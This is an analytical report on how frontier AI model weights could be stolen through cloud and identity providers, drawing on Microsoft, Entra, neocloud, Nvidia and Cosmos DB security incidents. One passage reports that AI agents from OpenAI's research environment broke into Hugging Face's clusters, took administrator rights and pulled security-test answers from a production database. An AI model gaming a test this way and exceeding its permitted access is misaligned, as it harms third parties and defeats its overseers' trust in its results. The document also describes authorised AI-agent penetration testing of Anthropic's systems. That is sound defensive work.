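Exchange Online is the email service that Microsoft runs for companies and governments. In May and June 2023, intruders got into the Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the board, a panel of American officials and private-sector experts, described it as affiliated with the Chinese government. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. At the State Department, the group got into 13 accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 emails.

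State Department staff noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. They had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that monitored a log of mailbox access. On 15 June they saw something odd in the mail system, and the next day the alert went off several times. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. They could write the alert only because the department had paid for a premium licence that included the log. Customers on cheaper plans did not have the log, and the board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

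Microsoft at first suspected a stolen password or a compromised device. On 26 June it discovered that the intruders were using tokens that carried valid Microsoft signatures but that its identity system had never issued. Someone outside the company was signing tokens with a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a signing key meant only for consumer accounts opened a government mailbox. In 2018 Microsoft began to publish the public keys for consumer and company accounts in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. It gave developers code that checked a token's signature but not whether the key was valid for that type of account. When the mail system moved to the common list in 2022, its developers assumed that the code made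 all the necessary checks, so they did not add the missing one. Exchange Online then accepted a request for company email that carried a valid signature from a consumer key.

The key was also past its retirement date, which Microsoft had set for March 2021. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that manual process. It had no automatic system to warn staff about the age of active keys. Stopping the replacements apparently avoided another outage that every customer would notice, but it left a seven-year-old key working for anyone who had a copy.

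It is still uncertain how the spies got their copy of the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that preserves part of a computer's memory when a program fails, and that Storm-0558 had found the file through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. It still thought that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment. Its investigators had worked through 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key, and it left open whether other keys had been stolen.

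Storm-0558 had already broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the device of an engineer whose company, Affirmed Networks, Microsoft had bought the year before. The group captured one of the engineer's access tokens and reused it to impersonate the engineer. Multi-factor authentication does little to stop this, because the real employee has already completed it.

Storm-0558 seems to have had a long interest in sign-in systems. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group with the people behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. It also linked that entity with the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of users. The Aurora intruders had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and where companies kept their keys. This history fits the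 argument that a supplier becomes a better target as more customers depend on it, and it is better evidence than a model with illustrative numbers.

### The missing tenant check of 2025

An attacker could exploit the second fault without a stolen key. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, gives each organisation its own tenant, run by Global Administrators who can change almost anything in it. Microsoft services such as Exchange can use an internal pass called an Actor token to fetch something from another service for a user. Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) reports in *One Token to rule them all* that an older interface to the Entra directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, he could act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator.

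He came across this while preparing conference talks about Actor tokens. He changed the tenant in a request, expecting a refusal, but the error message suggested that the interface had accepted the token and failed only to find the user. He confirmed the problem in a few other test tenants he was allowed to use and did not touch anyone else's data.

Even a cautious customer could not have prevented this. Entra's Conditional Access feature lets administrators set rules about who may sign in, from where and with what proof, but actor tokens bypassed all of these rules. The tokens also lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them in that time. Mollema thought Microsoft should never have created them.

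The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55241 in the public register of security flaws. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official entry, gives it a severity of 10.0, the highest score, while The Stack, a technology news site, put it at 9. The entry rates the flaw as easy to exploit over a network, with no existing rights in the victim's tenant and no mistake by the victim. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added to the entry that the exploit could be automated.

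Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August it further restricted who could obtain Actor tokens for the old interface. The register entry appeared on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse and had sped up its existing work to phase out this use of the old protocol.

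That statement deserves some weight, since Microsoft has internal records that customers don't. But Entra did not log requests for Actor tokens, and even if it had, the entries would have appeared in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's. The old interface did not log individual requests either. An intruder could therefore have read a tenant's user lists, security settings and stored recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving any record the victim could find.

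An intruder who only read data would have had a good chance of escaping notice, but one who tried to take over the tenant was more likely to leave a trace. If he had created an account or granted himself new rights, Entra would usually have recorded the change, though under the name of a real administrator. Mollema noticed that these entries also carried the name of a Microsoft service, which was an odd combination, and he published a way for defenders to search for it.

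The flaw probably did not extend to the separate national clouds that Microsoft runs for certain governments. These have their own signing keys, so Mollema thought it unlikely that a token from the public cloud would have worked there, though he could not test this. Within the public cloud, he saw little to slow an attacker down. Organisations often admit one another's staff as guests, and he reasoned that these connections would have exposed enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants within minutes. Microsoft's own tenant would likely have been among the first. He inferred this from steps he had tried separately in his own tenants. The scenario resembles the cascade that Geer and colleagues feared in 2003, but it would spread through trust between organisations rather than through identical PCs.

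### Possible reach and actual reach

The 2023 intrusion, like the 2025 flaw, could have affected an enormous number of customers. It stayed small mainly because the spies limited it. The board found that the stolen key and the missing check would have let them open essentially any Exchange Online account. They chose people who dealt with China, and every extra mailbox would have increased the chance of detection. The figure of 22 organisations therefore reflects the group's interests and the month or so before anyone noticed, not the strength of tenant isolation at Microsoft.

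The two flaws also gave access to different things. Storm-0558's forged tokens are known to have worked for email, which at an AI lab would have exposed plans, discussions and perhaps a few carelessly shared passwords, but not the storage that holds the weights. The flaw Mollema found could give an intruder administrator rights, and through them access to most other things in the tenant. A patient, state-linked group has shown that it will attack a provider's identity system, and a researcher has shown that one missing check in such a system can give access to nearly every tenant. There is no public evidence that a state-linked group has exploited a flaw that broad.

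Two cases at one company are too few to show how often such flaws occur, and the public record is incomplete. The board pointed out that cloud providers do not always register flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Customers may therefore never hear about some of them. Microsoft did register CVE-2025-55241, although customers had nothing to install. The quick repair counts in favour of shared services, since every tenant had the fix three days after Mollema's report, but nobody knows whether someone else had found the flaw before he did.

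### From the directory to the weights

A thief who became an administrator of a lab's directory would still need to gain access to the model weights. The directory contains accounts, groups and permissions. The weights are in storage that belongs to a cloud subscription, the account under which a customer rents machines and disks.

On Azure, an attacker who becomes a Global Administrator can be only a few steps from a lab's stored files. Mollema notes that Global Administrators can grant themselves rights over their organisation's subscriptions. Someone with full rights over a subscription can normally give himself permission to read the storage in it. The attacker would then have to copy some very large files out of the lab's network before anyone stopped him. Most of these steps make changes that should be logged, so a lab that watches for new administrators as closely as the State Department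 watched its mailboxes might catch him before he finishes.

It is not publicly known whether this route is open at any particular lab. OpenAI is the best-documented case because in 2024 it described research systems built on Entra and Azure. If that description still held in July 2025, the missing check presumably exposed OpenAI's tenant. Even then, an administrator might not have been able to reach the weights, because OpenAI may require approvals or network restrictions that a directory administrator cannot override.

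An intruder can also move from one company's cloud into another's. Many organisations give their staff a single sign-in for everything, and an intruder who controlled an Entra tenant could have used it to enter outside applications connected to that tenant. A lab that moved its weights from Azure to Amazon because it distrusted Microsoft's security would gain less than it hoped if its engineers still signed in to Amazon through Entra, because Amazon's system would accept the intruder's token as valid. The number of labs that share an identity provider may therefore matter more than the number that share a cloud, and outsiders know less about it.

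Three common safeguards could block this route. Hardware keys make a stolen password useless. With separate production accounts, people and programs handle weights through different accounts from the ones staff use for email and meetings. If the lab holds its own encryption keys, an intruder who copies the stored files without the key can't read them. How much each safeguard helps depends on what the intruder already has.

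| What the intruder has | Hardware keys for sign-in | Separate production accounts | Encryption keys held by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's password | Stop the sign-in | Keep a staff account away from the weights | Help unless the employee can use the key |
| A token copied from an employee's laptop | Little help until the token expires | Keep a staff account away from the weights | Help unless the employee can use the key |
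| Administrator rights in the staff directory | No help | Help if the staff directory has no authority over production | Help if the directory's administrators cannot grant use of the key |
| A way into any tenant at the identity provider | No help | Help only if production signs in through a different system | Help only if the key service does not rely on that provider's tokens |

The last row describes the shared risk, which ordinary good practice does least to reduce. Before July 2025, a lab could have put its staff in one Entra tenant and its production systems in another, and the same missing check would have exposed both. Encryption has a similar weakness if the service that releases the key accepts Entra tokens, because an intruder who can act as an administrator may be able to grant himself permission to use the key. The key needs a safeguard that the identity provider does not control,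 such as a key service with its own sign-in or a rule that a second person must approve each request through another channel. Even then, unless special hardware isolates the weights while the model runs, encryption protects only the stored copy, because the processors need the weights in readable form.

Separation can also fail in practice. Microsoft described its production environment as highly isolated. Staff needed background checks, dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware tokens to get in, and they could not use email or browse the web there. The company's leading theory is that the signing key left that environment through an operational error and ended up where a hacked engineer's account could reach it. Engineers at AI labs also have to debug systems and move files, and a copy of the model weights made for convenience would have none of the original's protection.

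### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup only months old, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. No one has reported that they got beyond the office systems. Cathedral did the work under a programme through which Anthropic lets outside researchers test its systems.

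Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but denied that the agents had reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. It also claimed that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. That claim and the 12-hour figure could both be true if the figure covers only the part that worked.

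Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating its implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Both have money at stake. Cathedral sells security and investors value it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Cathedral's report was still a draft at that point, and neither company had named the suppliers or the flaws.

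Anthropic's account is consistent with a working barrier between its office systems and its weights, but it does not establish how strong the barrier is. If Cathedral held back as it says it did, nobody knows whether its agents could have gone further, and a spy would not have held back. The failed attempt on Anthropic's own software is somewhat more encouraging, although only Anthropic has described it. Nothing published suggests that the agents forged tokens or crossed from one customer's tenant to another's, so the intrusion was not a provider-level failure like the one that gave attackers access to Exchange Online. But the suppliers probably have other customers, who may have had the same weakness and no outside tester to find it.

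Breaking into office systems can also help an attacker carry out a larger intrusion. When Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, it searched internal documents, seemingly for information about how Microsoft managed Azure and identity. Two years later it was signing its own tokens. Microsoft believes the two intrusions were connected, although the board noted that the company had produced no specific evidence. If Microsoft is right, the group used ordinary office files to gain access to other organisations' email, and the messages and transcripts that Cathedral reached at Anthropic could be useful to a thief in much the same way.

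## How customers of the same AI cloud are kept apart, and where that has failed

An intruder can also enter a cloud as a paying customer. Clouds rent machines to strangers and let them run almost any code, so an intruder can get inside an AI lab's provider without a forged token. Tenant isolation, a set of several barriers, has to stop the intruder from reaching other customers' systems. Providers differ in which barriers they build and how carefully they maintain them.

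### The barriers between tenants

The most complete separation is a dedicated machine, also called bare metal, where the customer rents a whole physical server and nobody else's programs run on it. Where customers share a server, the provider can give each of them a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the server's processors and memory among the virtual machines. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, use fewer resources than virtual machines. But all the containers on a machine share one operating system, so a program that escapes from its container may be able to take over the whole machine.

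CoreWeave, the neocloud that rents to OpenAI and Meta, gives customers whole machines and restarts each one from a clean state before another customer can use it, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *CoreWeave*. vCluster, whose software CoreWeave used, writes in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that CoreWeave's earlier service put several customers on the same machines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, criticised that design in March 2025 because someone who escaped from one container could reach another tenant.

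A lab with dedicated machines still shares other parts of the cloud with other customers. Training a large model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, often over a fast type of network called InfiniBand. Several customers' machines may be on that network, and settings called partition keys determine which of them can communicate with one another. Customers may also share storage servers, the software that monitors the machines, and the control plane. Each server also contains a small management computer that can restart it or reinstall its software. A customer who gained access to the network connecting these management computers might be able to interfere with other customers' servers.

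Encryption protects the weights mainly in storage, because a model needs them in readable form to run. Labs can also protect them during use with confidential computing, which relies on special hardware to seal off the memory. Microsoft states the limit of storage encryption in its Foundry documentation, promising to encrypt customers' own versions of models in storage "when not deployed for inferencing", meaning when they are not set up to answer requests.

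| Layer | What separates tenants | State of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Access rules and separate accounts | Usually encrypted |
| Network between machines | Virtual networks or partition keys | Readable unless the lab or the provider adds encryption |
| Processor memory | Dedicated machines, virtual machines or containers | Readable while the model runs, except on special hardware |
| Monitoring | Permissions on the records | Absent, but the records may show where a model runs |
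| Control plane | Accounts and permissions | Absent, but an intruder could grant himself access to storage or machines |

### Tests of 25 providers in 2026

SemiAnalysis, which rates AI clouds under the name ClusterMAX, examined 32 clusters (groups of connected machines) at 25 providers from April to July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the findings. The testers compared the installed software with published lists of flaws, checked how the provider had configured it, and sometimes built a demonstration to convince the provider. They used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, so an attacker of ordinary skill could have found the same problems.

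Several of the failures let one customer see that others existed. One provider had set up a separate partition for the testers on its InfiniBand network but had left the default partition active, so the testers could list 532 machine names and connection points, including other customers'. They did not try to go further. At another provider, a similar mistake made 80 machines visible, although the testers' own four machines could not reach one another properly. Such a list would not give a thief a copy of a model, but it would show which other customers were on the same network.

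A fault in one provider's monitoring system revealed more. The dashboard showed each customer only its own records, but the credential it used could read every customer's. The testers could see how busy other customers' processors were, the names of their projects, how much storage each directory used and how many requests their models handled. The customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The provider fixed the fault within a week. The records could show someone which machines were running models and where the largest files were, but they contained nothing that would let that person run a stolen model.

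In the worst case, the testers ran their own code inside another tenant. The provider used vCluster's free software to give each tenant its own control plane but ran different tenants' programs on the same machines. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date. The network did not properly block connections between tenants, and the program that manages each machine was reachable from the public internet. The testers saw three possible ways into a neighbour's tenant and built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. They tried it only on a second tenant the provider had set up for them.

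One of the real customers on that cluster was a company that sells access to open models. An intruder could have read its users' questions and perhaps altered the answers. Copying the models' weights would have gained the intruder nothing, since they were already public, but a private model on the same machines would have been no better protected. The provider fixed the cluster after the testers had followed up several times over a few months. vCluster confirms that the provider had ignored its advice to give each tenant separate machines. vCluster sells a product for doing this, but its account of the errors matches the testers' account.

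Dedicated machines avoid most, but not all, of these problems. Many neoclouds fit their servers with Nvidia's BlueField cards, small computers that handle the network connection and enforce the boundary between tenants. By default, whoever administers the server has privileged access to the card. That is sensible in a company's own data centre, but a customer who rents a whole server is usually its administrator, and so has access to the card meant to restrict them. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one server where the customer could reach the card. Reinstalling the server's software does not undo changes to the card, so one tenant could leave altered software there for the next. The testers did not report using this route to enter another tenant's systems.

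Nanos and colleagues gave every provider 90 days to make repairs and say none missed the deadline. When a provider was slow or hostile, they told its customers and investors. They checked some repairs themselves and relied on the provider's written assurance for others.

The tests are good evidence that some AI clouds have neglected basic precautions, but weaker evidence about the frontier labs. SemiAnalysis does not name the providers with cross-tenant failures or say how many of the 25 had each kind, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lab uses one of them. It lists "AI labs" among the customers whose information was exposed, but does not name them or describe any access to model weights. One provider blamed a missing network key on its rush to prepare the test machines, which suggests that the test clusters may have been less secure than those of large customers. SemiAnalysis also sells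 research on this industry and gains attention when its ratings expose something alarming.

Frontier labs also rent on different terms. Nanos and colleagues report that they take bare-metal clusters, require authentication for every connection, and generally give the provider's staff only read access. By contrast, one tested provider held a single key that gave administrator access to every machine in the cluster without a password. Anyone who stole that key could have bypassed the barriers between tenants.

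### One Nvidia flaw on many clouds

A lab that moves from one cloud to another may find the same Nvidia software on the new machines. One such program, the Nvidia Container Toolkit, connects containers to Nvidia processors, which they cannot use on their own. In May 2025, at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company now owned by Google, reported a flaw in the toolkit. The public register lists it as CVE-2025-23266, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

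When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host machine with full administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container without filtering out dangerous ones, so a hostile container could run its own code with the helper's rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a customer who did this on a shared machine could steal or alter the data and private models of everyone else on it. Wiz called the flaw a systemic risk because many managed AI services at all the major clouds rely on the toolkit. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same program the year before.

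The Nvidia flaw is closer to the Windows monoculture of 2003 than to the faults in Microsoft's identity service. With one forged token, an attacker could have entered tenants all over the world. An attacker using the Nvidia flaw could have reused the same method at every cloud, but at each one he would have needed an account and a place on the same machine as his victim.

The patching also resembles that of 2003. Microsoft could repair Entra for every customer at once, but after Nvidia published its fix for the toolkit on 15 July 2025, each provider had to install it. A year later, SemiAnalysis's testers used the same flaw to break out of containers at multiple providers. Only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower. Even large providers fell behind on Nvidia software. The testers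 found Azure running a driver older than the recommended minimum, although they did not show that anyone could break in through it.

There is no public sign that criminals or spies used the toolkit flaw. According to MITRE's register entry, CISA had recorded no exploitation by 18 July 2025, but that was only three days after the fix came out.

Running containers inside a virtual machine limits the damage from a container escape. When SemiAnalysis's testers escaped from their containers, they gained administrator access to a virtual machine, but the hypervisor still separated them from other customers. They did not try to get past it, so the test did not measure how strong that barrier was. Wiz also advised providers never to rely on containers alone to separate customers.

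The toolkit flaw is less of a threat to a lab with dedicated machines, because no other customer shares the server. The remaining danger comes from the lab's own containers, which engineers often build on software packages prepared by outsiders. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could tamper with one of these packages before the victim runs it. The attacker would then control a machine that might be holding the weights in memory, regardless of which cloud the lab used.

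### Google's and Amazon's own chips

A flaw in Nvidia's drivers, or in the toolkit that connects containers to Nvidia processors, would not affect a model that ran only on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google DeepMind comes closest to relying only on such chips, since it trains Gemini on TPUs, but the capacity Google has rented from SpaceX consists of Nvidia processors.

Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium, but it also runs Claude on Nvidia processors in Memphis. Claude has also run on Nvidia's GB300 machines in Azure since the summer of 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Claude models go live on Microsoft Foundry via Azure*). A thief needs only one copy of a model, so he could target the least protected chips. OpenAI, Meta and xAI also have models on Nvidia hardware. An Nvidia flaw could therefore matter to every leading American developer, though it would not reach every machine they use.

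Servers built around different AI chips, such as TPUs and Trainium, also rely on ordinary processors to run their operating systems, and those processors have had flaws of their own. In a project called Rain, the Dutch research group VUSec combined two processor weaknesses that researchers had discovered by January 2018. Manufacturers and cloud companies had added protections against each, but these did not stop the two in combination. The attack let a program in one virtual machine read memory belonging to the host or to another virtual machine. On Google Cloud, the group found a neighbouring web server and copied its private encryption key within hours.

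CyberScoop reported that the researchers worked on machines reserved for them, so they put no customer's data at risk. Google paid them more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. At Amazon, the same attack revealed only non-sensitive data about the host. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the data of customers on Amazon's Nitro system was not at risk. Both companies have since patched their systems. The two clouds' processors shared a weakness, but the software around them differed enough to change the result. Ranum made a similar argument about Windows machines in 2003.

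Rain would be a poor way to steal weights directly. VUSec says that such attacks leak data slowly and unreliably, and a large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. But a private key is tiny, and the right one could give a thief access to much larger files. The attack also needed older processors and a machine shared with the victim, so it is less relevant to a lab that rents entire new servers for training than to one that runs smaller services on shared machines.

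Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how Amazon has also applied formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, to the software that isolates virtual machines. This should rule out many programming errors, but it may do less against attacks like Rain, which exploit the behaviour of the processor that runs the code.

### Failures at hyperscalers and model hosts

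On 20 November 2025 Wiz reported that a customer could take over every database in Azure Cosmos DB, where Microsoft and other companies store data. Customers send queries to shared servers, which are supposed to limit each query to looking up or changing that customer's data. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that these restrictions failed to cover a feature of the underlying programming language, so a query could run its own code on the server.

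That flaw alone might have exposed only one group of servers. The larger error was that the server could use a signing key that worked for all customers. An intruder could use it to obtain the main key of any Cosmos DB account in any region, including accounts that their owners had closed off from the internet, and could also search a directory to find a particular organisation's accounts. Like the consumer signing key that Storm-0558 stole, this signing key was not limited to the customers or purposes it was meant for.

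Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours but did not finish replacing the key and rebuilding the system around it until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) treats that delay, and how little customers could do in the meantime, as more important than the flaw. A provider can quickly correct a faulty check for all its customers, but replacing a secret takes longer when thousands of live databases depend on it. Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no activity except Wiz's. Wiz belongs to one of Microsoft's main competitors and had a strong incentive to publicise the flaw, but Microsoft confirmed it and announced the repair.

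Labs would not normally keep weights in a service like Cosmos DB, which is designed for records rather than very large files. The more serious possibility, which Wiz suggested, is that access to Microsoft's internal databases could have led to attacks on other services. Entra ID stores some of its data in Cosmos DB. Wiz did not demonstrate such an attack, and it is unclear which of Entra's data an intruder could have changed.

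A flaw at Google came closer to allowing the theft of a model. Customers can also build their own models in Vertex AI, and its experiment-tracking tool gave storage areas predictable names. An outsider could claim one of these names before the customer did, and the software would then use the outsider's storage as if it were the customer's. The register entry for CVE-2026-2473, reproduced in Vulners' *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Experiments leads to RCE and Model Theft*, lists model theft, model tampering and running code in another customer's environment among the consequences. Amiad, of Focal Security, describes three flaws of this type at Google Cloud, some of which may overlap with this one. One of the three is also in Vertex AI. The Vertex AI flaws put at risk the models that customers were developing with the service. A lab that ran its own software on rented machines would not have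 been exposed unless it also used the affected tools.

Services that host other people's models have particular difficulty keeping customers apart, because running a model often means running a stranger's code. SC Media reported that Wiz gave this explanation in 2024, after it had crossed from one customer's environment into others' on SAP AI Core, as it had earlier on Hugging Face and Replicate. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them.

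Hugging Face later suffered a real intrusion by AI agents from OpenAI's research environment. From 9 July 2026 the agents sent files to the Hugging Face service that prepares uploaded datasets, which ran on shared machines and did not treat the files' contents as untrusted. By 11 July the agents had administrator rights over several of the company's clusters, where no rule stopped containers from requesting excessive privileges. Hugging Face contained the agents on 13 July. Six days later OpenAI detected the activity on its own side and said the models had been looking for the answers to a security test, which they took from Hugging Face's production database. Nanos and colleagues set out this sequence from both companies' accounts.

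The agents took test answers, and nobody has reported a theft of private weights. But they had more access than they needed to get the answers, and an intruder who wanted models might have used it to steal them. The case also shows that an intruder can get from software that processes strangers' files to the provider's own systems in two days, without starting with a stolen password.

Published failures are a poor guide to which clouds are safest. Microsoft and Google pay outsiders six-figure sums for reporting serious flaws, while Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid for such reports. More people therefore look for flaws in the hyperscalers, and more of what they find becomes public. Wiz's work on Cosmos DB and VUSec's work on Google Cloud also took a good deal of skill, whereas the neocloud tests found old software and wrong settings.

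### When the provider runs the model

So far the lab has been a tenant that operates its own software. When a cloud provider sells a lab's model through its own service, the provider may operate the software instead, and it can then leak the weights too. Customers see much the same product either way. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explain who does what for Claude, and Microsoft's Foundry documentation does the same for OpenAI's models.

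| Product | Whose infrastructure | Who operates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon's, though some older workspaces may use other machines | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft's | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft's | Microsoft |

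Amazon locks developers out of the Bedrock accounts that hold their models so that developers cannot see customers' prompts, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. This also prevents a developer's security staff from monitoring the account. Unless Amazon privately shares the records, a lab could not set up its own alerts, as the State Department had done in 2023, and would have to rely on Amazon's.

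Amazon says its own staff cannot get in either. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the software that runs models in Bedrock. The machines have no tools for people to sign in and accept only software updates with an approved signature. The parts that handle weights also produce signed measurements of the software they are running, so other systems can check it. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models now run this way.

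These protections are substantial if they work as Amazon describes. But Amazon explicitly promises only that operators have no technical means to reach "customer data", which in its examples means the questions people send and the answers they receive. The promise has exceptions for certain models, and Amazon may in limited circumstances store or review inputs and outputs to detect abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The same barriers presumably keep staff away from the weights, which are on the same machines, but a developer would want that in its contract.

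Removing the sign-in tools still leaves the update process as a way in. People at Amazon have to write, approve and sign the software that handles the weights. An intruder who took over that process might be able to install their own program without signing in to a machine, through the kind of trusted channel that distributed CrowdStrike's faulty file. They would probably have to deceive or bribe several people and defeat the automatic checks. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this at Amazon.

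A lab that rents ordinary machines from Amazon gets a similar promise. Amazon says that nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to its servers, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or see data on encrypted disks. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of commands, which Amazon records and which cannot access customers' data. CoreWeave lets its staff in with the customer's approval and records what they type, according to Nanos and colleagues. Either system is far better than one permanent key to every machine, but a lab has to take most of this on trust because it cannot inspect the provider's internal controls.

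Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, separate from OpenAI's services, so Microsoft holds a working copy of the weights. It tells Foundry customers that authorised employees may read prompts and answers flagged by its abuse system. They need a manager's approval for each period of access and must use specially secured computers. These rules cover access to customers' conversations, but not which engineers could reach the model itself.

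Providers may also need copies of a model's weights in several regions. Google Cloud can answer a request to a partner's model from any region that supports the model, which is practical only if the weights are already there. Each additional region puts readable weights in the memory of more machines, though the same staff and control plane may govern all of them.

A lab can limit which models it puts on a cloud provider's machines. In Foundry, Anthropic offers some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure's machines, but runs Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 only on its own infrastructure, part of which it rents from other clouds. Anthropic gives no reason for this arrangement, which may have more to do with capacity than with theft. While it lasts, an intruder who controlled the Azure machines behind Foundry would not find the weights of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public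 model, there. The intruder might find them at Amazon, where Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 on the service it operates itself.

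## The arithmetic of one breach exposing several labs

When a lab switches clouds or adds one, it changes the chance that its own weights will be stolen. It may also change the chance that a single break-in will take the weights of several labs. One chance can rise while the other falls, and simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

Dan Geer published a calculation of this kind two years after the 2003 report. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), he considered a company with y computers, each with a chance x of catching an infection over some period. If infections strike independently, the chance that every computer escapes is (1 − x)^y, so the chance that at least one does not is

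1 − (1 − x)^y

Geer assumed that an infection anywhere in the company would spread everywhere, because of what others had called a "soft chewy interior". The formula therefore gave the chance of losing the whole company. With 5,000 computers, that chance passes 50 percent once x exceeds about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 computers, 1 in 144,000 is enough. Geer also applied the formula to web browsing, at a time when the web had about 25 million sites. If about 3,400 of them carried an infection and each of the 5,000 employees visited one site at random, the company had an even chance of being infected.

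For AI labs, an intruder's possible entry points are a handful of providers rather than desktops. Geer's assumption about the interior becomes a question about tenant isolation: how many of a provider's customers can an intruder reach after breaking into it?

### Four labs on one to four clouds

Let q be the chance that a provider suffers a serious breach in a given year, and let s be the chance that such a breach reaches a particular lab's weights. Suppose there are four labs, q = 1 percent, and s = 1, which means a serious breach reaches every lab that keeps weights with that provider. These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured q for any provider, and s = 1 assumes that all of the provider's internal barriers fail.

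Suppose four labs each use a different provider, and each provider independently has a 1 percent chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that no provider is breached that year is 0.99^4, or 96.06 percent, so the chance that a breach reaches at least one lab is 3.94 percent. The chance that all four providers are breached in the same year, exposing all four labs, is 0.01^4, or one in a hundred million.

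If the labs share one provider, a breach there exposes them all, so there is a 1 percent chance that all four lose their weights and a 99 percent chance that none does. If every lab instead keeps copies with all four providers, a breach at any provider exposes every lab. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights and the chance that all four do are then both 3.94 percent.

| Arrangement (q = 1%, s = 1, illustrative) | Chance of reaching at least one lab | Chance of reaching all four | Expected number of labs reached in a year |
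|---|---|---|---|
| One lab on each of four providers | 3.94% | 0.000001% | 0.04 |
| Two labs on each of two providers | 1.99% | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| All four labs on one provider | 1% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Every lab on all four providers | 3.94% | 3.94% | 0.158 |

Sharing a provider makes it less likely that any lab suffers a theft, but in this example it makes a theft from every lab a million times more likely. The expected number of losses stays the same. People who call concentration safer and people who call it more dangerous can therefore agree on every input and differ only in which outcome they care about.

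A lab's own risk is 1 percent whether it has a provider to itself or shares one with all its rivals, so a self-interested lab has little reason to ask where its rivals keep their weights. The overlap matters to those a joint theft would harm, such as a government that wants to keep the best models from another state, but they are not parties to the labs' contracts with providers.

Copying weights to more clouds is the only change in the table that increases the expected losses. If each provider is down with probability a, a lab with copies at m providers goes offline only if all of them fail, which has probability a^m. If each provider is breached with probability q, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − q)^m, or about mq when q is small. Using four clouds instead of one therefore makes a total outage far less likely, but makes theft about four times as likely.

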